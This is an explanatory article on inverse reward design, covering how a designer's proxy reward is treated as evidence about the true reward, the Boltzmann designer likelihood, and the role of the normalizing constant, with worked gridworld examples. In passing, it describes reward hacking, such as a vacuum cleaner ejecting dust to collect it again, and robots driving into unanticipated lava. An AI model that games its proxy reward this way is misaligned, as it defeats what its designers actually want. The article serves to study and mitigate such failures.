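# The designer likelihood in inverse reward design and how it is approximated

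## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the question a likelihood answers

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function assigns numbers to situations, and the agent acts to make the total of those numbers as high as it can. Engineers ordinarily treat the function as the definition of the agent's task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence of what the designer wants, because the designer chose it over other functions with certain wishes and surroundings in mind.

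Extracting that information requires a model of how people's wishes lead them to write particular reward functions. Statisticians call such a model a likelihood. We can only state it precisely once we have formal definitions of the world, the reward and the agent.

### Environments, rewards and planners

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also include a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends. For a robot on a grid map, the state is the square it stands on, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the transition probabilities give the chance of ending up on each square after a move.

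A Markov decision process without its reward function describes how the world works, but not what anyone wants from it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as "MDP\R"; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a world model. The *training environment* is the world model for which the designer wrote the reward.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states that a robot passes through, written $\xi$. To compare trajectories, both papers use rewards that are weighted sums of features. A feature is some measurable property, such as whether a square is grass. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of feature totals along a trajectory and $w$ a list of weights, one per feature. The reward of the trajectory is then

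$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

that is, each total times its weight, added up.

Suppose a robot can reach its target by only two routes. One crosses eight squares of dirt, and the other crosses two squares of dirt and three of grass. With weights of +20 for the target, −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, the dirt route earns 20 − 8 = 12 and the grassy shortcut earns 20 − 2 − 9 = 9. The dirt route would still earn more with any grass weight below −2 and the other weights unchanged, so the robot's behaviour doesn't determine the weights. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and also that different behaviours can be optimal for the same reward.

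The *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward and an environment into behaviour. A hard planner always takes the best trajectory, so in the example it always takes the dirt route. A soft planner takes each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))$, so it takes every trajectory some of the time and better ones exponentially more often. The rewards of the two routes differ by 3, so it takes the dirt route about 20 times as often as the shortcut, since $e^3 \approx 20$. If the weight on grass were −2.1, the difference would shrink to 0.3 and the ratio to about 1.35. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the soft planner in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to explain the behaviour of people who act nearly in line with some reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use it to model how the designer expects the robot to behave.

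A planner's *feature counts* are the average totals of each feature that its behaviour produces. The hard planner in the example has counts of 8 for dirt and 0 for grass; the soft planner has about 7.7 and 0.14, because it occasionally cuts across the lawn. Abbeel and Ng point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a behaviour's expected reward is the weighted sum of its feature counts, so two behaviours with the same counts are equally good under every choice of weights.

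### How a good reward fails somewhere else

Choosing the weights is hard, as Abbeel and Ng illustrate with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane, and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but they doubt that they could assign numbers to these trade-offs with any confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the robot behaves as desired. Two decades later, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still describes trial and error as the common approach.

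Designing a reward by trial and error can fail when the robot meets something the designer didn't anticipate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target and keep to dirt paths where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, writes a reward for those, and sees the robot do well. The robot is then deployed somewhere with lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives through it and is destroyed.

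Suppose the three squares of grass on the shortcut in the example above were lava instead. Alice left lava out of her reward, so it has, in effect, a weight of zero, which is better than the −1 for dirt. The shortcut would then earn 18 and the dirt route 12, so a robot that optimizes the written reward would take the shortcut.

The paper also gives a version of the story with a different fault. Alice trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, and defines the reward on its output. When the system encounters lava, it produces a meaningless label, so the reward for the lava square is arbitrary. This version is probably more realistic, since few robots have a ready-made lava detector that lacks only a weight. It also makes inferring the weights harder, because no feature stands for lava alone. Either version sets up the problem, because in both the training environment contained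 no lava, and no amount of testing there would have exposed the mistake.

The problem also arises in less dramatic settings than lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' conference abstract describes a reward designed for clean roads that makes a car drive too fast on snowy ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows the designer's trial and error. Alice is building an assistant that buys airline tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins with a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She notices and adds a weight of −5 on stops, and the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one available. Alice makes no further changes. She has forgotten overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one while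 she was watching, and it buys one on its next purchase.

Alice wrote the *proxy reward*, with weights $\tilde{w}$. The *true reward*, with weights $w^*$, expresses what she wants. The ticket assistant and the robot in the lava both have only the proxy reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort the resulting failures into two categories that were already used in AI safety. A negative side effect occurs when the proxy leaves out something important, as with lava. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust to collect it again. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still lists inverse reward design among the remedies, beside newer ones such as averaging the parameters of several reward models.

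### The reward design problem and its inverse

The idea that a written reward might differ from the goal behind it predates 2017, and in earlier work the difference was deliberate. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what reward function one should build into a learning agent, with animals and evolution as the model. They start from a given agent, a space of reward functions it could have, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness over the environments. It is often different from the fitness function itself.

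In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated creature lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning different numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. All the rewards that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Performance peaked when the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry. Making the reward for not being thirsty too high kept the creature from eating often enough.

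A perfect planner with full knowledge of its world would not need the hint about water, since it could work out that drinking makes eating possible. The creature is a simple learner and benefits from having the hint built in. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, showed this by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan. In their foraging task, a specially chosen reward gave no advantage over the designer's own at depth zero, where the agent moves at random, or at depth eight, which was enough to behave optimally. At depths in between, it helped a great deal. In this line of work, the agent is the limited party. The designer has a clear objective, searches through the candidate rewards, and deliberately departs from the objective to compensate for the agent's weaknesses.

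Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take over the set-up and move the limitation to the other side. Their *reward design problem*, which they credit to Singh, has four parts:

- the true reward;
- a world model, which is the training environment;
- a set of reward functions among which the designer chooses, the *proxy set*;
- a planner, which gives the behaviour that each proxy would produce in the training environment.

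The designer's task is to pick a proxy from the set so that the resulting behaviour earns a high true reward. The true reward replaces fitness, and the one environment the designer has in mind replaces the distribution of environments. The planner is competent, so if the proxy differs from the true reward, it is because designers make mistakes and think of only some situations.

*Inverse reward design* is the reverse of the reward design problem. The training environment, the proxy set, the planner and the proxy that the designer wrote are known, but the true reward is not. The task is to infer how plausible each candidate for the true reward is, assuming that the designer solved the reward design problem reasonably well. Mindermann and colleagues stress that these candidates need not come from the proxy set, since a designer may only be able to write simple weighted sums while wanting something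 more complicated.

Inverse reward design is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone perform a task and infers the reward that the person is pursuing. In inverse reward design, the machine learns from a reward function that someone wrote instead of from demonstrations. It still has to infer the true reward even though it already has a reward function, because, as the lava story shows, people write reward functions in particular circumstances and with particular oversights. The inference therefore needs a model of how people write reward functions.

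### From a proxy to a belief about the true reward

This kind of inference follows Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the plausibility of each candidate true reward before anyone has seen the proxy. The *likelihood* is the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the *posterior*, the plausibility of each candidate given the proxy. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the same rule to demonstrations, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

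Suppose the robot's builders initially think it equally likely that Alice dislikes grass or that she doesn't care about it. Alice then writes a proxy that penalizes grass. A designer who dislikes grass would write that proxy with probability 0.3, and an indifferent one with probability 0.1. (These figures are again invented.) The proxy is three times as likely if Alice dislikes grass, so observing it raises the robot's probability that she does from 50% to 75%.

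Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base the method on an assumption about designers, stated at the start of their paper, that a proxy is probable to the extent that the behaviour it produces *in the training environment* scores well on the true reward. No trajectory in Alice's training environment touches lava, so the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and cannot affect how well any proxy performs there. A designer who dreads lava would therefore write Alice's proxy with the same probability as one who is indifferent to it. As long as the prior does not tie the weight on lava to the other weights, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, whereas a literal reading of the proxy would fix it at zero.

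The inference only leaves open whether lava is safe, without giving any evidence that it is dangerous. This uncertainty helps a robot only if the prior gives some probability to lava being bad and the robot plans cautiously when the reward weights are uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with cautious planning when they test it on simulated maps.

The argument also requires the likelihood to depend on the training environment, which is not true of every model of proxy rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, treats the proxy as a noisy version of the true reward that is statistically independent of the environment given the true reward. That assumption rules out the main explanation inverse reward design gives for why a designer omitted lava, namely facts about the environment.

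The likelihood describes a choice among alternatives, so the proxies the designer could have written but didn't are part of the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, although the sentence does not strictly imply it, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, how much Alice's penalty on grass reveals depends on which other proxies she could have chosen and how well each would have served someone with her wishes on a map of grass and dirt.

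The likelihood is the probability that the designer would have written this proxy if the true reward were $w$. The robot has to infer the true reward from the proxy, and it does this with Bayes' rule, so everything specific to inverse reward design is in the likelihood.

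## How the model scores a designer's choice of proxy reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base the likelihood on the assumption described above, which they call Assumption 1. Under this assumption, a designer is more likely to write a proxy that makes the robot behave better in training, as judged by the true reward. To find the probability of a proxy, we therefore work out how a robot with that proxy would behave in the training environment, then score that behaviour with the true reward.

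### The calculation, step by step

Suppose the true weights are $w^*$, and we want the probability that the designer writes a particular proxy $\tilde{w}$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Hand the proxy to the planner and let it plan in the training environment.
2. Record the feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$ of the resulting behaviour.
3. Multiply each count by its *true* weight and add up the products. The sum, $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$, is the true reward the designer can expect from writing this proxy.
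4. Multiply the sum by the rationality parameter $\beta$ and take the exponential.
5. Do the same for every proxy the designer could have written, and divide the number for $\tilde{w}$ by the total.

Steps 1 to 4 make up Equation 1 of the paper:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

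Here $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment, $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$ is the probability that the planner takes trajectory $\xi$ when it has the proxy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those trajectories. The true weights are the same for every trajectory, so they come out of the average and leave $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$. Adding step 5 turns the proportionality into an equation:

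$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\sum_{v} \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\phi_v)}$$

The sum runs over every proxy $v$ in the proxy set, and $\phi_v$ stands for the feature counts that $v$ produces. Mindermann and colleagues also write the denominator as a sum, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as an integral because weights can vary continuously. This normalizing constant takes a lot of computation because every term requires a plan.

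The model uses the true weights to score the path the robot takes when it plans with the proxy weights.

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly designers favour better proxies; at $\beta = 0$ they pick at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that we can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward's scale from choices. If we double all the true weights and halve $\beta$, the probability of choosing each proxy stays the same, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the weights is fixed.

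Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a soft planner, which is more likely to choose trajectories that score well on the proxy. They model the designer with the same kind of rule, as more likely to choose proxies whose resulting behaviour scores well on the true reward. Both rules are exponential, so the model contains one exponential inside another.

### Two routes and three candidates

A small invented map illustrates the calculation. The robot can reach its target by two routes. The short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of grass, and the long route crosses six squares of dirt. The reward for arriving is the same on both routes, so we can leave it out. The example uses a hard planner.

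Alice can write one of two proxies. One penalizes grass enough to send the robot the long way round, and the other sends it across the grass. She writes the first. The robot considers three candidates for her true reward, gives them equal prior probability, and assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | True reward of long route | True reward of short route | Likelihood of Alice's proxy | Posterior |
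|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Q | (−1, −3, −10) | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| S | (−1, −1, 0) | −6 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

If P is the true reward, the likelihood of Alice's proxy is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8}) = 1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.881$. If S is the true reward, the long route is two points worse than the short one, so the likelihood is $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.119$. So a designer who barely minds grass would still write the long-route proxy about one time in eight. The three likelihoods add up to 1.881, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior.

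P and Q differ by ten points per square of lava, but they receive the same score because neither route touches lava. If Q was twice as probable as P in the robot's prior, it is still twice as probable in the posterior.

The total probability that lava is harmful rose from 0.333 to 0.468, but only because the list of candidates is short and the one that drops out, S, treats lava as harmless. If we add a fourth candidate with weights (−1, −1, −10), the probability is one half both before and after. Similarly, Mindermann and colleagues point out that when the designer of their flight-buying assistant forgot about overnight flights, her proxy showed only that the nonstop flight was the best one on offer.

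The likelihood also depends on the planner. Suppose the two proxies have the weights (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and the planner is soft. Alice's proxy now sends the robot the long way 88% of the time, and the other proxy does so 12% of the time. The behaviours differ less than before, so her choice of proxy matters less. The likelihoods become 0.821 for each of P and Q and 0.179 for S, and the posterior probabilities become 0.451 for each of P and Q and 0.098 for S.

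### Behaviour as the evidence

The likelihood depends on the proxy's weights only through the feature counts they produce. Two proxies that produce the same counts in the training environment therefore have the same likelihood under every candidate and lead to the same posterior. On the two-route map, with a hard planner and a dirt weight of −1, any grass weight below −2 produces the long route, so grass weights of −2.1 and −50 give the robot the same evidence.

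Because the inference depends only on what the proxies make the agent do, Mindermann and colleagues let the designer choose among simple rewards while the robot infers a complicated one. In their simulations, choices among linear rewards were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms, which depend on combinations of features. The simulated designers chose according to the likelihood itself, so the result shows what the inference can recover when the model of the designer is right.

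With a soft planner, the size of the weights matters again, since the robot takes the long route 55% of the time when the grass weight is −2.1 and 88% of the time when it is −3. So "the same behaviour" means the same behaviour from the planner the designer had in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that two true rewards should count as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the training environment. Equation 1 satisfies this only approximately. With true weights (−1, −2.1, 0), the long route is better, as it is under P, but by only 0.2 points, and the likelihood of Alice's proxy falls from 0.881 to 0.55. Candidates get exactly the same likelihood when they agree on how much better or worse each proxy's behaviour is than the others, as P and Q do.

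Exact ties are still common, and lava is not their only source. In one of the paper's test maps, two sensors report the terrain and always agree during training, so every square of grass adds one to both grass counts. Only the sum of the two grass weights then affects the likelihood, so a true weight of −3 on one sensor's grass reading has the same effect as −3 on the other's, or −1.5 on each. After deployment the sensors disagree about lava, and the robot is rightly unsure which to rely on.

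If Alice wrote (−1, −3, 0), a robot that reads the proxy literally would conclude that P is true and Q is false, although the training environment gave her no reason to prefer one to the other. It would also treat grass weights of −2.1 and −50 as very different wishes of Alice's.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give an example outside gridworlds of how much a proxy can leave open. A robot arm must trade off efficient motion against its distances from a person and a table. They considered 1,371 combinations of weights and wrote a proxy, with equal weights on all three features, that worked well in two training environments. They treated the designer as perfectly rational, so each combination was either consistent with the proxy or not. The proxy ruled out many combinations. The rest all fitted the training behaviour but produced widely different motions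 in two other environments, some of them too close to the person.

A proxy is scored only by the behaviour it produces, which makes it similar to a demonstration, the evidence used in inverse reinforcement learning. If Alice had demonstrated the long route by steering the robot herself, the likelihood on the two-route map would have been the same. The difference is that a demonstration is compared with every trajectory the person could have taken, while a proxy is compared with the other proxies.

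Suppose we add a detour of seven dirt squares to the map. Someone steering by hand might take it by mistake, so it counts as an alternative and lowers the likelihood of a long-route demonstration under P from 0.881 to 0.665. But a hard planner would never take the detour under a proxy that penalizes dirt, because the long route is one square shorter, so the likelihood of Alice's proxy stays at 0.881.

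### Why the exponential

Any rule that gives better proxies a higher probability would satisfy Assumption 1, not only an exponential one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt the exponential as their model of an approximately optimal designer without arguing for it. Jeon and colleagues give an argument for it in an appendix.

A perfect designer would always write the proxy whose behaviour has the highest true reward. Herbert Simon proposed that real people *satisfice* instead, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a condition on averages. Let $s_i$ be the true reward of the behaviour that proxy $i$ produces, and $p_i$ the probability that the designer writes it. On average, the designer falls short of the best available reward by some amount $\epsilon$:

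$$\sum_i p_i s_i = \max_i s_i - \epsilon$$

With three or more proxies to choose from, many sets of probabilities meet this condition. Suppose three proxies score −6, −7 and −8, and the designer's choices average half a point below the best. She might choose each of the best two half the time, or the best one three-quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise. Jeon and colleagues pick among these possibilities using the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, the modeller takes the most evenly spread distribution that fits what is known, because any other would build in information that nobody has. The measure of spread is the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

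To maximize it, we attach one multiplier, $\lambda$, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and another, $\beta$, to the condition on the average reward. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \lambda + \beta s_i = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p_i \propto \exp(\beta s_i).$$

This is the rule in Equation 1. Jeon and colleagues take the result from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. In the example with three proxies, the probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Each point of lost reward multiplies the probability by 0.434, so $\beta$ is about 0.83.

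The derivation also matches each size of average error to exactly one value of $\beta$, with larger errors giving smaller values. A designer who never errs has an infinite $\beta$, and one who loses as much as random choice has a $\beta$ of zero. A designer who loses even more has a negative $\beta$ and favours bad proxies. On the two-route map, a $\beta$ of 1 means that a designer with true reward P loses 0.24 points on average, compared with 1 point for picking at random.

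This neat argument covers less than inverse reward design needs. It treats one true reward at a time, so it does not show that designers with different true rewards share the same $\beta$, as Equation 1 assumes. If Alice's true weight on grass were −4, the short route would be four points worse than the long one, and with $\beta$ still at 1 she would lose only 0.07 points on average. Holding $\beta$ fixed makes designers more accurate when more is at stake. That seems to me as plausible as a fixed average error, and the appendix gives no reason to choose between them. Simon's satisficer also differs slightly in that he takes any option above a threshold rather than aiming for an average.

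The exponential form also follows from assuming that the factor by which a designer favours one proxy over another depends only on the difference between their scores, whatever else is on the list. For three proxies A, B and C, the factor for A over C must equal the factor for A over B times the factor for B over C, while the differences in score add up. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be an exponential. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of two points makes one proxy 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the other, and a gap of four points makes it 7.4² ≈ 55 times as likely.

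The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wanted to describe how people choose. Pitis extends it to agents that act over many steps and uses the premise to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. Pitis names near-duplicate options as the main case in which the premise fails.

Both arguments apply only when there are at least three options. With only two, as on the two-route map, the average error alone determines both probabilities, and any increasing function of the difference in scores passes the consistency test.

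Noisy judgement can also produce the same rule. Suppose Alice estimates how well each proxy would do, makes an independent random error each time, and writes the one that looks best. Pitis cites a result by John Yellott that, with three or more options, her choices satisfy Luce's premise only if the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, which yields the exponential rule. Other kinds of error yield other rules, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this wider family, known as random-utility models, as an equally intuitive account of noisy choice.

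Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain imperfect choice by the effort of searching. When someone draws options at random and keeps the best one, each further draw helps less. In their illustration, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. Jeon and colleagues regard this account as complementary to theirs, though more complex than they need. It suits reward design fairly well, since an engineer who tunes weights by trial and error stops at some point. But all of these arguments derive the exponential from general premises about choice, not from observations of people writing reward functions.

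### Proxy rewards as one kind of choice

Jeon and colleagues mainly aim to show that many kinds of human feedback fit a single formula. They call feedback a *reward-rational choice* if we can model it as an approximately optimal pick from a *choice set*, which contains the options the person had. A *grounding* translates each option into robot behaviour, so that we can score it with the true reward. The probability that the person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the expected reward of its grounding.

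| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | All possible trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | All instructions the person might give | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, with equal probability |
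| Proxy reward | The proxy set | What the planner does with the proxy in the training environment |

Equation 1 is the formula for proxy rewards. Under this scheme, the robot has to be told the proxy set. In a comparison, the person sees both options, but nobody records which reward functions Alice considered when she chose a proxy. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit choice set is risky because the robot may get the set wrong.

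Researchers still use the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that many of the scheme's formulas are hard to apply directly because they require a very large, possibly infinite, set of choices.

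Language fits the same scheme, which supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison of reward design with conversation. They draw on models in which a literal listener interprets words literally, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant. In reward design, the planner optimizes the proxy as given, the designer chooses the proxy with that planner in mind, and the robot infers the true reward.

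A pragmatic listener also learns from what a speaker leaves out, but in the model an omission is evidence only if including the missing term would have changed what the robot did. A penalty on lava would have changed nothing in the training environment, so Alice's silence about lava is not evidence that she is indifferent to it.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the connection with language. It scores a speaker by the reward the listener goes on to earn, whereas models of conversation usually score a speaker by whether the listener ends up with true beliefs. In the paper's simulations, a guide helps a novice pick mushrooms, either with an instruction to pick a particular one or with a description of how good a feature is, such as spots. The descriptions need not be true. Guides who cared mainly about the current patch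 often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, much as a designer may write weights that are wrong in general but work well on the training map. Guides who considered more than two patches used only descriptions.

When the novice knows how many patches the guide has in mind, working back from the guide's words to the rewards is equivalent to inverse reward design. Novices who did this did better in later patches than novices who took the words literally, and their advantage was largest when the guide was thinking only of the present patch. But novices who overestimated a short-sighted guide's foresight overgeneralized and did worse than the literal ones. Novices who inferred the guide's foresight along with the rewards drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that risk.

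## What the normalizing constant does and why it is hard to compute

The likelihood has a denominator, $\tilde Z(w)$, which adds up over all the proxies the designer could have written. Bayes' rule brings in another. Written out in full, the posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)} \cdot \frac{P(w)}{P(\tilde w \mid \tilde M)}.$$

The denominator $P(\tilde w \mid \tilde M)$, called the evidence, is the probability that Alice writes this proxy, averaged over the true rewards she might have in mind, so computing it means integrating over them. It is a single number, and dividing by it only makes the posterior sum to one. On the two-route map it is 0.627, the average of the three likelihoods. $\tilde Z(w)$ is computed for a fixed true reward $w$, over all the proxies Alice might have written, so each candidate for the true reward has its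 own value of $\tilde Z$.

### Evidence cancels and Z̃ does not

$\tilde Z$ is easy to confuse with the evidence, as one NeurIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did. The draft described a constant that integrates over proxies, and the reviewer objected that the integral in Bayes' rule runs over true rewards. The reviewer feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper" but suspected that the notation was to blame. The reviewer later reported understanding the clarified section much better and updated the score.

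The term "normalizing constant" is misleading because the quantity changes with the parameters. For this reason, Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) put "constant" in quotation marks in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* and suggest the physicists' term "partition function" instead.

The difference matters as soon as a robot tries to compute the posterior. With many candidates, the usual approach is to wander among them at random in such a way that the time spent at each one is proportional to its posterior probability. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the Metropolis algorithm for this. The robot stands at a candidate $w$, picks a nearby candidate $w'$ at random, and works out how much more probable $w'$ is:

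$$\frac{P(w' \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)}{P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)} = \exp\left(\beta\,(w'-w)^\top\tilde\phi\right) \cdot \frac{P(w')}{P(w)} \cdot \frac{\tilde Z(w)}{\tilde Z(w')}.$$

If the ratio is at least one, the robot moves to $w'$. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. The evidence cancels because it is the same for both candidates, so the robot never has to compute it. The two values of $\tilde Z$ differ, so they remain in the ratio.

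Here are the numbers for the two-route map at $\beta = 1$, with one proxy per route:

| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$ | $\tilde Z(w)$ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, −3, 0) | 0.00248 | 0.00281 | 0.881 |
| Q | (−1, −3, −10) | 0.00248 | 0.00281 | 0.881 |
| S | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.00248 | 0.02079 | 0.119 |

The long route has a reward of −6 under all three candidates, so the numerator is the same in every row. A robot that left out $\tilde Z$ would accept every proposed move among P, Q and S, so it would learn nothing from Alice's proxy and end with its prior. With $\tilde Z$ included, a robot at P accepts a proposed move to S only 13.5% of the time, while a robot at S always accepts a move to P.

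### Calibration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe $\tilde Z$ as a calibration term. It adds up how good the behaviour from each proxy would be if the candidate were the true reward. The likelihood then compares the behaviour Alice chose with that total, so a candidate doesn't become more likely just by assigning high reward to all behaviour.

Suppose we add a candidate with weights (+1, +3, 0), the reverse of P, to see why the likelihood needs $\tilde Z$. A designer with these weights enjoys every square of ground and enjoys grass most. The long route is worth 6 to them and the short route 8, so they would usually write the short-route proxy, and the likelihood of Alice's proxy is only 0.119. But the numerator for Alice's proxy is $e^{6}$ under this candidate and $e^{-6}$ under P. Without $\tilde Z$, the robot would conclude that Alice is about 160,000 times more likely to love grass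 than to hate it, even though her proxy keeps the robot off the grass.

The same thing happens when robots learn from demonstrations, where the constant is computed over trajectories. In an example from *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023), a robot must learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. The "horizontal" reward never rises above −5 at any angle, and the "vertical" reward never falls below about −1.6. Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the paper's formulas give a 95% probability that the person wants it horizontal. If the robot drops the constant, the probability falls to 3%, because even the worst angle under "vertical" has a higher reward than the best angle under "horizontal".

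Hoegerman and Losey also tested this in simulations of a robot arm pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. In each task, 100 simulated people each gave three demonstrations. The robots that ignored the constant made the largest errors in every task, whether the demonstrators were noisy or consistent.

Dropping the constant is harmless if it has the same value for every candidate, since it then cancels just as the evidence does. For linear rewards whose weight vector has a fixed length, Hoegerman and Losey's condition for this is that the possible feature totals form a sphere centred at zero. This is slightly too strict, because the totals only need to be spread in the same way in every direction from zero, as they also are in a solid, evenly filled ball. Counts of dirt and grass squares don't meet even this looser condition, because they can't be negative.

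### Shifting the features

Because of calibration, the posterior doesn't change if we add the same list of numbers $\phi_0$ to the feature totals of every trajectory in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Proposition 1.

Suppose the robot's starting square is grass, and the software now counts that square after previously leaving it out. Both routes gain one square of grass, so the choice between them is unchanged, but the value of the long route falls from −6 to −9 under P and from −6 to −7 under S. A robot without $\tilde Z$ would now calculate that S is 7.4 times as probable as P, when P is actually 7.4 times as probable as S.

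The proof has two steps.

1. The planner behaves as before. With a proxy $v$, the reward of every trajectory changes by the same amount, $v^\top\phi_0$. A hard planner's best trajectory is therefore still the best. For a soft planner, every trajectory's weight is multiplied by $\exp(v^\top\phi_0)$, and this factor disappears when the planner turns the weights into probabilities. So each proxy's feature counts simply move from $\phi_v$ to $\phi_v + \phi_0$.
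2. The likelihood stays the same. Its numerator gains a factor $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$, and so does each term of $\tilde Z(w)$:

$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top(\tilde\phi+\phi_0))}{\sum_v \exp(\beta\, w^\top(\phi_v+\phi_0))} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)\sum_v \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\sum_v \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)}.$$

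This holds for every $w$, and the prior is untouched, so the posterior is the same.

The factor $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$ is different for different candidates. It cancels only because $\tilde Z(w)$ contains it too.

The likelihood needs $\tilde Z$ even when the zero point is chosen carefully. On the two-route map, if we subtract four squares of dirt and one of grass from both routes, their counts become (2, −1) and (−2, 1), and $\tilde Z$ takes the same value, 3.09, under P and S. The numerators alone then give the right odds between P and S. But a candidate with a grass weight of −12 has a numerator about 8,100 times as large as P's and a likelihood only 1.14 times as large, so without $\tilde Z$ the robot would favour ever more extreme weights.

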